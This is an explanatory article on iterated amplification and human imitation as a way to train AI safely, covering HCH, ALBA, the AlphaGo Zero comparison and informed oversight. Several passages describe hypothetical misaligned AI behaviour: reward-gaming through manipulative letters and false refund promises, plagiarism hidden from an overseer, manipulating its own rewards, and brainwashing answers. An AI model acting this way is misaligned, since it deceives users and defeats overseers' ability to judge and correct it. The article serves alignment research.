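# Human imitation as the distillation step in iterated amplification

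## Why would anyone train a powerful AI to copy people?

Iterated amplification, also called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), is a proposal for training AI systems to do work that is too large or complicated for any person to do, or even to check. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano developed it in a series of blog posts in 2016 and 2017. The proposal repeats two steps. First, a person works with many copies of a weak AI, and the group gives better answers than the weak AI gives alone, but is slow and expensive. Second, developers train a new, fast AI to do what the group does. Copies of the new AI then replace the old ones in the group, and the process starts again.

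In the simplest version of the second step, the new AI learns by imitation, meaning it is trained to produce what the group would have produced. This looks like an odd choice, since people who want a powerful AI usually want it to outperform them. The argument for imitation starts from a weakness in the main alternative, rewarding a system for good results.

### Rewards and what they measure

Every machine learning system needs a training signal, some indication of how well it is doing that can be used to improve it. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. A short program can determine who won a game of Go. A person can label a photograph, or steer a robot by remote control to show it what to do. Neither source works for designing a city's transit system or securing a large computer network,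 because no single person can carry out the task or understand enough of it to judge someone else's work.

Suppose a company wants software to answer customer letters, a job one experienced clerk has done until now. The company could collect the clerk's past replies and train a system to write the reply the clerk would have written to each new letter. This is imitation learning. The system is an imitation learner, or imitator, and the clerk is its demonstrator. The company could instead let the system write its own replies, score each one, and adjust the system to make high-scoring replies more likely. This is reinforcement learning, and the score is the reward. Customers could provide the scores by reporting how satisfied they are, or the clerk could read and rate each reply. Researchers use the word overseer for the person whose behavior or judgement the system learns from, so the clerk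 is the overseer whether the system copies the clerk's replies or learns from the clerk's ratings.

Customer ratings are plentiful and cheap to collect, and they work well enough at first because better letters earn better ratings. But the company wants customers to get good service, and the rating records only whether they say they are satisfied. As the system gets better at raising the rating, it may eventually write letters that raise it without providing good service, for example by promising refunds that will never arrive. Because training relies on the rating alone, it reinforces these letters just as it does good ones.

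Christiano and colleagues gave the same example on the scale of a society. User-reported satisfaction is easy to measure and may be a good proxy for long-term benefit to society, which is very complicated. But a system that maximizes reported satisfaction may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. They treated this as a case of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure loses its value once it becomes a target, and warned that such failures could lead to systemic crashes at large scale.

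Waiting for the true result is rarely practical. A government could judge an economic policy by several years of growth, but a learner that needs many thousands of trials cannot wait years for each one. Developers therefore use a short-term proxy on the very tasks where the stakes are high and the true goal is hard to state. The problem gets worse as systems become more capable, since a weak system may never find ways to exploit the proxy, such as writing a manipulative letter. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, says that a system cannot learn a task without a training signal, and that the wrong signal can lead it to learn unintended and sometimes dangerous behavior.

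One possible repair is inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring what people really want from their behavior and rewarding that. Christiano and colleagues doubted that it would extend to tasks beyond human ability. The method would have to predict what people would prefer without their mental limits, which requires an accurate and very complicated model of human thinking. Nobody could check the model against those preferences, because they can never be observed directly.

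### The safety of a copycat

Training an AI to imitate people avoids the need to write down a goal. *Against mimicry*, a post on *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, describes the simplest form of the idea, a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and then does it. To make the prediction concrete, the post describes a user who operates the AI by remote control, with outputs in exactly the same format as the AI's own. The user may know things that the machine does not. For example, a clerk may remember a customer's phone call from last week, while the software sees only the customer's letter and has to make the best prediction it can from that. The copycat can also use methods other than imitation to make its predictions, such as a planning algorithm that helps predict which plan the user would follow.

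Such a system is attractive because, in the post's words, it "never does anything you wouldn't do". It will not devise a scheme to take over the world unless its user would do so in its place. Christiano valued this argument partly for its simplicity, since a person can follow it without knowing how the system works inside. Imitation also addresses the problem with customer ratings, because training rewards the imitator only for matching the clerk. If the clerk would not have promised a false refund, a letter that promises one is a mistake, even if it pleases the customer.

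Christiano made a similar point about a more elaborate scheme in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. In that scheme, one AI learns to produce work that a second AI cannot tell apart from a human's. Both train only on whether the second AI guesses correctly, not on what happens in the world afterwards. Any effort to bring about a result in the world comes from the human's own decisions about how to do the task, which Christiano thought made a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely.

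Cohen and Hutter apply this reasoning to human extinction in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few of the people who might gain it would accept extinction. An imitator that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of anyone and easy to tell from a real person, whereas an advanced imitator will probably imitate well. They conclude that anyone who predicts such an outcome has to justify every step leading to it, and they dispute six attempts to provide that justification.

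This is a good argument within limits, and it needs no theory of human values. How far it applies depends on the person copied and the quality of the copy. An imitator of a dishonest clerk will write dishonest letters, and people have done great harm without threatening the survival of the species. Christiano judged the copycat seriously flawed, because a machine that cannot match a person exactly must differ from that person somehow, and common measures of closeness can favor the wrong differences.

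### The ceiling

AI systems are often trained to imitate people. Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, pointed out that object recognition systems copy human labelers, translation systems copy human translators and voice transcription systems copy human transcribers. The main exceptions were reinforcement learning and game-playing programs, which pursue an externally defined objective. Christiano's concern was that imitation might stop working and that developers would then replace it or add to it. He did not expect the imitating systems to become dangerous as they grew.

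Imitation might stop working because even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for training AI on rewards learned from human feedback, made this point. When imitators do surpass people, it is typically by carrying out the same actions faster and more reliably. An AI that imitates a clerk might answer ten thousand letters overnight, but it could not answer a legal question that defeats the clerk. Imitation also needs demonstrations from experts, while people who could not do a task themselves can often give feedback on it. The agenda concluded that imitation learning was unlikely to be competitive in the longer term, though it allowed that imitators might be useful as research assistants in the search for something better.

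Later writers with different aims accepted much the same limit on imitation. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes getting useful work from models that predict people. It says imitation has many of the same safety benefits, because an imitator is also only trying to produce what safe humans would produce, but that there is no reason to expect a pure imitator to generalize beyond the ability of the people it copies. Silver and Sutton (2025) write that imitating humans reproduces many human capabilities to a competent level, but they expect superhuman ability to come mostly from agents that learn from their own experience.

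The ceiling is a problem for safety as well as performance. If a company can choose between a safe system that is only as good as the clerk it copies and a riskier one that is much better, the safe system may not stay in use for long. A method that is safe only because it is weak does little to make strong systems safe. Christiano tried to avoid this trade-off by changing who, or what, the learner copies.

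### Copying a person who has help

An AI trained to copy experts may end up far beyond what any person can do alone if those experts use AI systems in their demonstrations. Christiano wrote in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* that many researchers concerned with AI safety had shown little interest in mimicry because it seemed unable to go beyond the human level. He agreed that an imitator of an unaided expert would never outperform the expert. He called it a big open question whether copying experts who use AI could make full use of whatever AI abilities were available.

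*Against mimicry* gives an example from robotics. A person may be clumsy at controlling a robot by hand, so one AI handles the basic motions while the person decides which motions to make. A second AI then trains on their joint performance and learns to combine the motions to perform a complex task.

The clerk can do the same with letters. After training the first imitator, the company gives the clerk fifty copies of it. When a customer writes to dispute three years of charges, the clerk asks one copy to go through each year's account and another to find the terms of the contract. The clerk then compares their results and writes a better reply than the clerk could have written alone in an afternoon. The company collects many such replies and trains a second system to produce them directly. This second system imitates the clerk and the helpers together, so at best it can be as capable as the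 whole group. The clerk can then work with fifty copies of the second system, and the company can train a third.

In amplification, a person consults many copies of a weaker AI, and together they form a slower but stronger system called the amplified team. In distillation, a fast learner trains to stand in for that team. Without distillation, every member of a team might need a team of its own, and the work required would soon become unmanageable. Amplification is also necessary, because otherwise each new learner could at best equal the one before.

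Distillation does not have to work by imitation. Christiano and colleagues noted that the team could instead define a reward for the learner to maximize. The choice matters a great deal because the safety case for imitation applies to a learner that does what its overseer would do. A learner that maximizes its overseer's ratings is again optimizing for a score, even if a wiser judge now assigns it.

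### From mimicry to the 2018 paper

Christiano's early posts on mimicry already relied on repeated improvement of this kind, which he called "bootstrapping". On 29 January 2016 he described an idealized version called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person named Hugh has a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. No one could build this machine, but it describes precisely what the loop might approach if every copy were perfect. Christiano thought HCH was the best available way to specify a person's "enlightened judgment", though he granted that it had plenty of problems.

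ALBA (algorithm learning by bootstrapped approval-maximization) followed in February 2016. Its learners were trained to maximize the overseer's approval. In October 2016 Christiano took up amplification as a separate problem, asking how someone with plenty of time and computing power could improve on a given way of choosing actions. A post of 19 March 2017 set out the general scheme, of which ALBA was one implementation. Christiano put the chance that this basic strategy could eventually produce safe and fully competitive reinforcement learning agents at perhaps as high as 50 percent, and called the scheme as it stood extremely incomplete.

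Christiano and colleagues published the first experimental paper in October 2018. They tested the loop on small algorithmic puzzles, using a hand-written program instead of a human. On 29 October, Christiano began a sequence on the AI Alignment Forum, *Iterated Amplification* (2018), which republished many of the older posts, so arguments from 2016 and 2017 often have a later date there.

### From one person to a team of copies

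Christiano called a system "benign" if it is not optimizing for anything its users would object to, even if it makes mistakes. His hope for the loop rested on an argument by induction. Suppose distilling a benign overseer always yields a benign learner, and a person working with copies of a benign learner always forms a benign team. Then if the first overseer is benign, so is every later system in the series, however capable it becomes. Christiano presented this argument as plausible and said he had not yet formalized it.

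The copycat argument somewhat supports the first assumption, at least where distillation works by imitation and the copy is close. It gives much less support to the second, because people who are each harmless can still produce, as a group, a result that none of them would have chosen. The original assurance also becomes harder to interpret with each round. When a system copies one clerk, "what you would do" refers to something the clerk can do and others can observe. A few rounds later, the system copies a team whose members are copies of other teams, and no person has ever done that team's work. The central question about the scheme is whether the system at that stage is still as safe as a copy of one person.

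## How could copying a human with AI helpers exceed human ability?

An imitator can at best match what it copies, so the loop depends on each team being better than the one before it. Assuming at first that every copy is perfect makes it easier to see how this could work.

### One person and ten questions

The first learner, A₀, copies a person, H, answering questions alone. H then gets access to A₀, and the next learner, A₁, copies the answers H gives with that help. Each later learner, Aₙ, copies H consulting Aₙ₋₁. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) writes Amp(M) for a human who answers a question with access to a model M, and calls it "imitative amplification" when M is repeatedly trained to imitate Amp(M).

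Suppose H is a clerk who wants to find the date of the first letter, in a company archive of a million, that promised a customer free repairs. At a minute per letter, reading them all would take the clerk about eight years of full-time work. But the clerk may ask AI helpers ten questions before answering. A₀ can read one letter and report its date and whether it contains the promise. The clerk can therefore search ten letters by asking A₀ about each one and picking the earliest date among those that contain the promise. A₁ learns to do this directly. The clerk can then search a hundred letters by giving ten to each of ten copies of A₁, and A₂ learns to do that. After four more rounds, A₆ can search the whole archive, although the clerk has never done anything harder than read a letter, divide a pile into ten or compare ten dates.

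One answer from A₀ stands for one human contribution. One answer from Aₙ stands for H's own contribution plus everything behind ten answers from Aₙ₋₁. If Tₙ is the total, then T₀ = 1 and

Tₙ = 1 + 10Tₙ₋₁

| Learner | What it copies | Letters it can deal with | Human contributions behind one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₀ | H alone | 1 | 1 |
| A₁ | H with ten calls to A₀ | 10 | 11 |
| A₂ | H with ten calls to A₁ | 100 | 111 |
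| A₆ | H with ten calls to A₅ | 1,000,000 | 1,111,111 |

Nobody has to assemble this tree of people. Each training example for A₆ takes one human and ten calls to A₅, which answers at once because it has already learned to work without helpers. If every round needed 10,000 examples, the seven learners would need 70,000 human answers in total. Without the intermediate learners, 10,000 examples of the full tree's work would take about eleven billion human answers.

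In the version that Christiano and colleagues built, the process likewise performs only one step of decomposition at a time, yet the final learner should approximate an exponentially large team of copies of H. The learner doesn't have to work the way the team does. Because it trains on questions and final answers, it may find a shortcut that treats a problem as a whole. They considered this important because solving the parts of an interesting problem separately can be very inefficient. They also pointed out that the training questions have to include the subquestions H will ask, since a helper that has only seen questions about whole archives would not help H read a single letter.

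The archive example shows that perfect copying is a strong assumption. A₆ has to give, in one quick step, an answer that depends on a million letters, and a learner that has not taken them all in has no obvious shortcut. The archive problem is also unusually easy to divide, since its parts all look alike.

Mathematical problems divide less neatly. In the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano's post on the idealized version of the loop, the commenter Vaniver described a person who cannot prove a conjecture but could do so with the help of three smaller results. The person asks copies to prove them. Each copy may in turn need three smaller results, and so on until a copy gets a statement simple enough to prove. Each copy then returns its proof to whoever asked for it. Copies in different branches might prove the same result thousands of times without knowing it.

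Another reader, Richard Kennaway, objected that such a tree only gives the answer the person would have reached alone, but faster. Christiano has agreed that amplification works no better than letting the human think for an arbitrarily long time. But in practice, a system that can answer today a question that would take a person a thousand years far exceeds human ability. The objection matters more for questions that a person would never answer correctly, however long they had.

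### The limit of the series

If the rounds continue forever, the series approaches HCH, in which H consults a perfect copy of H who can do the same. Hubinger notes that training reaches this limit only if the predictor is perfect on every possible input, which would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. *Humans Consulting HCH* therefore also defines versions that use a real learning system.

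The version that corresponds to imitation is HCHᴾ, where P is some prediction algorithm. HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. P only has to predict one person who has read some answers, and those answers are themselves P's predictions. To predict HCH directly, P would have to guess the outcome of an endless tree of people in one go. Christiano expected HCHᴾ to make worse predictions than direct prediction would, but to be easier to build.

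A second version, max-HCHᴬ, uses a reinforcement learning algorithm A. Its output is whatever A produces when it tries to get the best evaluation from a human who can consult max-HCHᴬ.

Neither version can be more capable than the algorithm inside it, and Christiano wrote that this was clear from the definitions. He did not know whether they would match that algorithm, but his intuition was that max-HCHᴬ probably could and HCHᴾ probably could not. One likely reason HCHᴾ might fall short is that a predictor may have abilities that never help it predict H. If P could find a brilliant chess move that H would miss even with helpers, an accurate prediction of H would leave that move out.

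The loop can give a powerful learning algorithm something harder to copy, but it does not make the algorithm itself more powerful. A predictor that could learn to do the work of a thousand people uses little of that capacity when it copies one clerk. It uses more when it copies the clerk working with ten AI helpers, and more again when the clerk has ten better helpers.

### More than one solution

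The definition of HCH refers to itself, which causes a difficulty. HCH is a fixed point of amplification and perfect copying, meaning that this process leaves it unchanged. In a comment on *Humans Consulting HCH*, the user cousin_it objected that there are probably many such fixed points, some of them strange. For example, the machine might give an answer that brainwashes H into giving the same answer to everyone else.

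A simpler case shows why this can happen. If H just repeats whatever the machine says, then a machine that always answers "yes" perfectly imitates H consulting that machine, and so does a machine that always answers "no". Christiano agreed that HCH has no unique definition unless every chain of questions eventually ends in one that H answers without help. He added that if a bad solution exists, somebody has to rule it out.

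A series that starts from A₀ avoids the ambiguity for any finite number of rounds, because A₀ consults nobody and each later learner has a definite target. The ambiguity can return if developers save effort by training a single system that both learns from the team and works in it. Christiano warned that when such a system helps set its own rewards, it could manipulate them in a way that rewards further manipulation. Having H sometimes work without the system, or with an older copy of it, would help prevent this.

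### The comparison with Go

In October 2017, DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and quickly became stronger than any human. Christiano responded almost at once with *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, which presents the program as a proof of concept for his strategy.

AlphaGo Zero has a neural network that takes a board position and outputs p, a probability for each possible move, and v, an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program runs a search of 1,600 simulated continuations, using p to choose which ones to explore and v to judge the positions they lead to. The search produces a new set of move probabilities, π, which usually favors much stronger moves than p. Training then adjusts the network to bring p closer to π. The improved network makes the next search better, which gives the network a better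 training target. In Christiano's comparison, the network is the fast learner, the search is amplification, and training the network on the search results is distillation.

The same idea had appeared a few months earlier under the name Expert Iteration. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, tested it on the board game Hex. They first trained a network to imitate an ordinary search program, and the network became about as strong as the program, winning 87 of 162 games against it. They then used the network to guide the search. This combination beat the original search program in 97 percent of games, whereas the original program won only 56 percent when it ran for twice as long. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) builds on Expert Iteration to train language models.

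AlphaGo Zero also gives a rough idea of how much playing strength a fast copy of a search keeps. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reports Elo ratings of 5,185 for the full program and 3,055 for its network without search. A 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The network alone was nearly as strong as the earlier program that beat the European champion in 2015, which used search and was rated 3,144. But it was more than 2,000 points below the search it had been trained to match.

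DeepMind also trained a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict human experts' moves. It predicted those moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of starting to train. In Go, training a network to copy a stronger version of itself worked much better than training it to copy people.

### Go has a winner

The comparison breaks down at one point, which is visible in the quantity that AlphaGo Zero's training tries to make small. Apart from a term that keeps the network's internal weights from growing too large, it is

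(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

where the sum runs over the possible moves a. The second part is imitation, and it shrinks as the network's move probabilities approach those of the search. The first part compares the network's estimate v with z, the actual result of the game, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Since the search uses v to judge positions, the results of finished games influence which moves the network goes on to imitate.

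Iterated amplification has a counterpart to the second part but not to the first, the external objective. Christiano and colleagues called this lack the key difference between their method and Expert Iteration. When H answers a question by combining ten subanswers, no external rule determines whether the answer is good. The only standard is the one implicit in how H combined them. OpenAI said that Expert Iteration reinforces an existing training signal, while iterated amplification builds one up.

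Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who did not expect the scheme to succeed, based an objection on this difference. He imagined a Go-playing network whose moves get somewhat better the longer it runs. Developers could train a second network to jump straight to the state the first reaches after 100 steps, run it for 200 more, and repeat. But if the first network's play eventually stops improving, this process only reaches the same point sooner. The network's only measure of progress is its own evaluation of its play. By the same reasoning, a loop built around a person works only if that person's thinking would become very good when extended far enough.

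Christiano did not dispute this, but he did not think it was a strong objection. He expected that people, even with only a short time each, would eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions humanity faces. When a reader raised a similar point in 2019, Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the reason for running experiments.

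The objection implies that the loop's success depends heavily on H, though not that the loop must fail. Lost games tend to expose a Go program's bad habits, but if H has a bad habit of reasoning, every copy has it too, and the loop can correct it only if H, with help, would notice it.

### Getting past every level

In his March 2017 post, Christiano described what the loop needs to keep improving. He had learners trained by reward in mind, but the argument also applies to imitators if they are limited by what they can learn to imitate.

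First, for every level of capability short of the highest, there must be some AI below that level that forms a team above it when H consults many copies. Second, giving H a better helper must never produce a worse team. Third, the new learner must keep every team ability that its learning algorithm can learn. It cannot be expected to keep more, because a team may solve a problem that no fast network could solve in one step, and imitating the team does not teach even a powerful network abilities that the team never displays.

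Under these conditions, the series can stop improving only at the limit of the learning algorithm. Suppose it got stuck at some lower level. By the first condition, some AI below that level would be good enough to form a team above it. The series would eventually produce a learner at least as good as that AI, and by the second condition that learner's team would also be above the level. By the third condition, the next learner would keep the gain, so the series would rise past the level. Christiano warned that this reasoning relies on a "leaky abstraction", because capability is not a single quantity. One system may translate better while another proves more theorems.

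Every distillation loses some of the ability that amplification gained, so the system improves only if the loss is smaller than the gain. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018) describes a round as two steps forward and one step back. Anthony and colleagues made the same point about Expert Iteration: the search's lead over the current network limits how far the next network can improve, and the quality of the imitation determines how close it gets to that limit.

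The first condition is the hardest to establish, and Christiano invented a case in which it fails. A person's brain contains a random function that turns any string of ones and zeros into a single digit, and the only way to find the digit is to read the string to the person at one symbol per second. If each session lasts an hour, a copy of the person can hear at most 3,600 symbols. No copy can hear the whole of a 4,000-symbol string, so no team of copies can find its digit, however large the team is.

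Real knowledge might have a similar structure. In October 2016 Christiano considered an H who has one day for each task, has never encountered calculus, and must help write a very good textbook on general relativity. Perhaps nothing shown to this person would make them understand the theory within a day. The understanding would then have to be spread across many copies of H, who would have to write correct sentences about the theory even though none of them understood it. Christiano wrote that this sounded like a hard problem.

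Christiano was nevertheless fairly hopeful about it. In the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH*, cousin_it asked what a tree could do if it had ten levels and each person had one day and could ask ten questions. Such a tree contains 1,111,111,111 days of human work, or about three million years. Christiano guessed that getting from no calculus to general relativity was "in the ballpark", at least if messages could include references to other copies, though he added that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that one day is not enough to become fluent even in calculus, and asked what the people at each level would be doing.

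Zhu defends the optimistic view with an argument about time. Zhu assumes that someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years, and that each drop of 20 IQ points makes progress a hundred times slower. A person with an IQ of 120 would then need 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, or two billion. In the ten-question example, one answer from A₁₂ stands for 1.1 trillion contributions. At a day each, they would take about three billion years.

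The comparison makes the numbers look manageable, but both assumptions are guesses. One person thinking for two billion years is also very different from a trillion people each thinking for a day, because the long-lived thinker can learn calculus in the first year and use it ever after, while each of the others has to start again from arithmetic. Christiano's later, stronger form of HCH tries to deal with this by letting the copies talk directly and share a written memory. Zhu compares them to ants in a colony, carrying out a process none of them has to understand, and admits some confusion about the details. Such a colony might be very capable, but if no member understands the whole process, it is less clear that the members' good intentions would guide it.

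According to Hubinger, imitative amplification will be too weak to be useful if hard problems require flashes of intuition that a tree of people cannot reproduce. It should be strong enough if the people who provide the training data can always break a task they cannot do into easier ones. Go and the search for a letter can both be broken down this way, so success with them is weak evidence about problems that nobody yet knows how to divide.

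### What the loop would cost

A loop that met all three conditions could still require too much human time or training to be practical. To reduce the human time, Christiano and colleagues trained a second model to predict how H asks subquestions and combines the replies. They expected this to take much less data than learning the whole task. Training a long series of learners also takes time, but if each learner takes only a fifth as long to train as the next, all the earlier ones together add at most 25 percent to the time needed for the last.

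Christiano's 2017 estimate deals mainly with the cost of supervision. Making the learner safe and reliable may require extra training runs, which he put at 10 percent. The rest depends on how often training has to call on the team, multiplied by how much more the team costs than the learner. With one call to the team for every 10,000 runs of the learner, and a team that costs 1,000 times as much per run, the total is

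10% + 0.01% × 1000 = 20%

Christiano offered these as figures he would be happy with and had no measurements to support them. The overhead is very sensitive to the number of calls, rising from 20 percent to 1,010 percent with one call for every hundred runs. Pure imitation is especially sensitive because every new training example is an answer the team has to produce.

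## Which of the proposals really used imitation?

In *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (2019), William Saunders, posting as William_S, wrote that the version of iterated amplification that usually came to mind used imitation throughout, with a team answering questions and a fast learner copying the answers. Christiano replied in the comments that he usually named reinforcement learning as the intended distillation method, except perhaps in his post on AlphaGo Zero.

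Neither description fits all of his proposals from 2016 to 2018. ALBA trained every learner by reward, another proposal relied on prediction alone, and others left the choice open.

### ALBA, one round at a time

Christiano's ALBA post of February 2016 defines two interlocking series of systems, one fast and one slow.

- B₀ is a human.
- Aₙ is a reinforcement learner whose capacity the developers deliberately limit. Bₙ₋₁ rates each action that Aₙ takes, and the rating is the reward.
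- Bₙ is Aₙ steering a long computation one step at a time, with an external memory for intermediate results.

In the company that answers customer letters, B₀ is the clerk, who rates the replies A₁ proposes. The clerk never has to write a reply, and A₁ may settle on wording the clerk would not have thought of.

A₁ cannot settle a dispute over three years of charges in one quick action, but it can take a small step, such as choosing which year to examine, passing that year's account to a fresh copy of itself, or writing a subtotal to memory. B₁ is the slow system formed when A₁ takes many such steps in a row. B₁ can then rate A₂'s proposed replies to letters about such disputes.

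The human appears in this definition only as B₀, so a machine does the rating from the second round on. In Christiano's later versions, every team includes a person.

Christiano's code repository *alba* makes the step-by-step computation concrete. An agent works with numbered messages and can view a message, ask a question or send a reply. A question can refer to a message by its number instead of repeating the contents. If an agent asks "what is #1 plus #2?", the program creates a new agent that can look up both messages. An agent can therefore pass on a long document without reading it.

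### The two lemmas

Christiano based his safety argument for ALBA on two claims, which he called lemmas but argued for informally. Both concern "aligned" systems, roughly, systems that are trying to do what their user wants.

The Bootstrapping Lemma is about amplification. If Aₙ is aligned, then Bₙ is also aligned, and it is more capable than Aₙ.

According to the Oversight Lemma, training Aₙ with Bₙ₋₁'s ratings as its reward produces an aligned Aₙ if Bₙ₋₁ is aligned and more capable than Aₙ.

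Together, the two lemmas give an induction. The clerk is aligned and more capable than the deliberately weak A₁, so A₁ is aligned by the Oversight Lemma. The Bootstrapping Lemma then implies that B₁ is aligned and more capable than A₁. Developers can now allow A₂ somewhat more capacity than A₁, as long as it stays below B₁, and the Oversight Lemma applies again. Repeating these two steps raises the capacity of the aligned learner each round.

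This argument depends on the limit on capacity. If A₂ could become as capable as its learning algorithm allowed, it might overtake B₁, and the Oversight Lemma would no longer apply to it. Christiano pointed out in 2017 that developers can control capacity when they use a series of separate learners, but that it is much less clear how to do so when a single system is both the learner and the helper in the team.

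Critics have questioned the Bootstrapping Lemma, and the post *ALBA: can you be "aligned" at increased "capacity"?* disputes that "aligned" has any meaning apart from a given capacity. Christiano himself identified a gap in the Oversight Lemma. An overseer can be more capable than the learner overall but still know less about a particular action, because the learner may have noticed something the overseer missed.

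### What the overseer may not know

Christiano's example of this gap was plagiarism. Suppose an AI is asked to draw an original picture, and a smarter overseer rates the result. The AI takes an existing picture and changes a few details. The AI needs to have seen only that one picture, but the overseer would have to consider every picture the AI might have copied to rule out plagiarism. Being smarter does not help the overseer much, because the evidence is in how the AI made the picture, and the overseer sees only the result.

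Ratings work well if the overseer is better informed than the learner about what is good, because the learner's best estimate of the rating is then also its best estimate of the action's real value. When the learner has relevant information that the overseer lacks, the two estimates differ, and training rewards the learner for following the rating. For example, A₂ might have learned from thousands of letters that a certain polite sentence leads customers to drop valid claims, while B₁, which rates one reply at a time, might detect only that the sentence is polite.

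Informed oversight is the problem of giving the overseer enough of the learner's knowledge to judge its actions properly. One approach is to show the overseer how the learner reached its decision. This is straightforward if the drawing system looked at a stored painting while it worked, since the developers can report which painting it used. It is much harder if the system memorized the painting during training, because the memory is spread through its weights.

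Christiano also suggested training the learner to explain its actions, for instance by pointing out similarities between its drawing and the pictures it trained on. But an honest explanation will sometimes lower the rating, so informing the overseer can conflict with getting a high rating. He hoped that once the overseer understood how an action exploited its biases, it would no longer be misled, which seemed especially plausible if the overseer was smarter than the learner.

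Researchers are still looking for such methods. The research program of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, includes an optional tool for determining whether a model's outputs look good "for the right reasons".

Imitation does not always avoid the problem. Developers might train the learner to fool a discriminator, a second AI trained to distinguish the learner's work from the overseer's. If the overseer draws original pictures and the learner draws derivative ones, the discriminator may be unable to tell the difference, for the same reason that a human judge could not. The developers can't show the discriminator how the learner works, because that would reveal who drew the picture. Christiano thought other ways of training imitators might do better, but he knew of none that could plausibly scale to general behavior in complex environments.

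### Prediction, reward, or either

HCHᴾ, which Christiano defined a month before ALBA, uses only prediction. Developers can sometimes have the human answer a question, then train the prediction algorithm P on the difference between its prediction and the human's answer. Nobody has to judge whether an answer is good, so the human does not need to be more capable than P, whereas ALBA's overseers must be more capable than their learners.

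ALBA has more in common with max-HCHᴬ, the companion definition based on a human's evaluations. Christiano distinguished max-HCHᴬ from a system that seeks the highest score HCH would give. He thought seeking HCH's score was much more likely to produce good actions. But nobody can run HCH, so conventional training methods would have no feedback. ALBA replaces HCH with a chain of overseers that can produce ratings.

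By January 2017 the training signal had become an open choice. *Scalable AI control* (Christiano, 2017), a set of slides for a talk, described a loop in which an expert first trains a weak agent through imitation learning, expert feedback or inverse reinforcement learning. The agent and the expert then work together and think for longer to reach better decisions, and the process repeats.

The slides also explain why reward was so prominent in the early proposals. Christiano wanted to take whatever kind of AI turned out to work and build an "aligned analog" that was nearly as efficient, so each kind of AI poses a separate problem. He was working on reinforcement learning that does not plan with an explicit model of the world, which needs a reward function. The slides call producing one the key challenge. The same goal would call for an aligned imitator in a field where the most capable systems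 are imitators.

The general scheme of March 2017 kept this flexibility. The whole team's judgement provides a reward function for the next learner. Christiano called this "reward learning" and allowed several methods for it. The team can rate the learner's actions directly, or it can demonstrate the task while a discriminator rewards the learner for work that resembles the demonstrations. Developers can also infer from the team's behavior what it seems to be trying to achieve, and reward that.

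A reinforcement learner can therefore be an imitator, if it is rewarded for resembling the team. Once developers turn the inferred reward into a function that scores the learner's behavior, that function is in effect another overseer, and the learner may have information that the function doesn't account for.

The *alba* code combines imitation and reward. Its main function works only if someone replaces a placeholder called TransparentHybrid with a real algorithm for "imitation+RL". Christiano warned that the system had "deal-breaking problems" and would definitely not be aligned if anyone used it with powerful AI. He wrote the code to state the proposal precisely and ran it only with mocked-up abilities.

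One version in the repository runs without any missing parts, and it works by copying. A program called Memoizer stores what the slower system did in each situation and calls that system again whenever a new situation arises. Its copies are exact, but it can't use them to answer questions it has not seen. Christiano implied that users would have trouble getting it to do anything.

In his October 2017 post on AlphaGo Zero, Christiano described what he called the simplest form of the loop. It trains only a weak policy, a fast rule for choosing actions, to predict what the slower amplified system will eventually decide. This is imitation, and it is the exception he mentioned to William_S.

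The first experiments, published in 2018, also trained the learner to reproduce the amplified system's answers. OpenAI said the method worked by demonstrating how to break a task into parts, "rather than by providing labeled data or a reward function". DeepMind's research agenda on reward modeling, published the same year, discussed the approach under the heading "Imitating expert reasoning". Someone who first read about iterated amplification in 2018 therefore had good reason to think of it as an imitation scheme.

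### Imitative and approval-based amplification

In 2020, Hubinger gave the two main versions separate names. In imitative amplification, the model M learns to give the answer that Amp(M), a human with access to M, would give. In approval-based amplification, M learns to give the answer that Amp(M) would rate most highly.

These can differ a lot. Suppose the clerk's team answers a certain kind of complaint with an apology 70 percent of the time and a short explanation 30 percent of the time. The team would rate the apology 0.8 and the explanation 0.7, but it would give 0.9 to a third reply that it would never write.

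| Possible reply | How often the team writes it | Team's rating | Perfect imitator | Perfect approval-maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 70% | 0.8 | 70% | 0% |
| Short explanation | 30% | 0.7 | 30% | 0% |
| Third reply | 0% | 0.9 | 0% | 100% |

The third reply may be an improvement that the team failed to think of, or it may only sound better. Hubinger allowed for both. If people recognize good ideas more easily than they produce them, approval-based amplification should be more capable, and ratings may also teach the learner more efficiently than a simple measure of distance from the team's answer. But the learner might produce convincing ideas that prove useless when tested, and that risk matters in judging whether copying or approval is the safer signal.

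The two versions also approach different limits. Imitative amplification approaches HCH, which contains only humans, whereas approval-based amplification approaches a tree in which humans alternate with models. The newest model is trained to get the approval of a human who consults an older model, which was itself trained to get the approval of a human consulting a still older one. Predicting what the tree would do therefore requires knowing how each of these models behaves, as well as how the humans behave.

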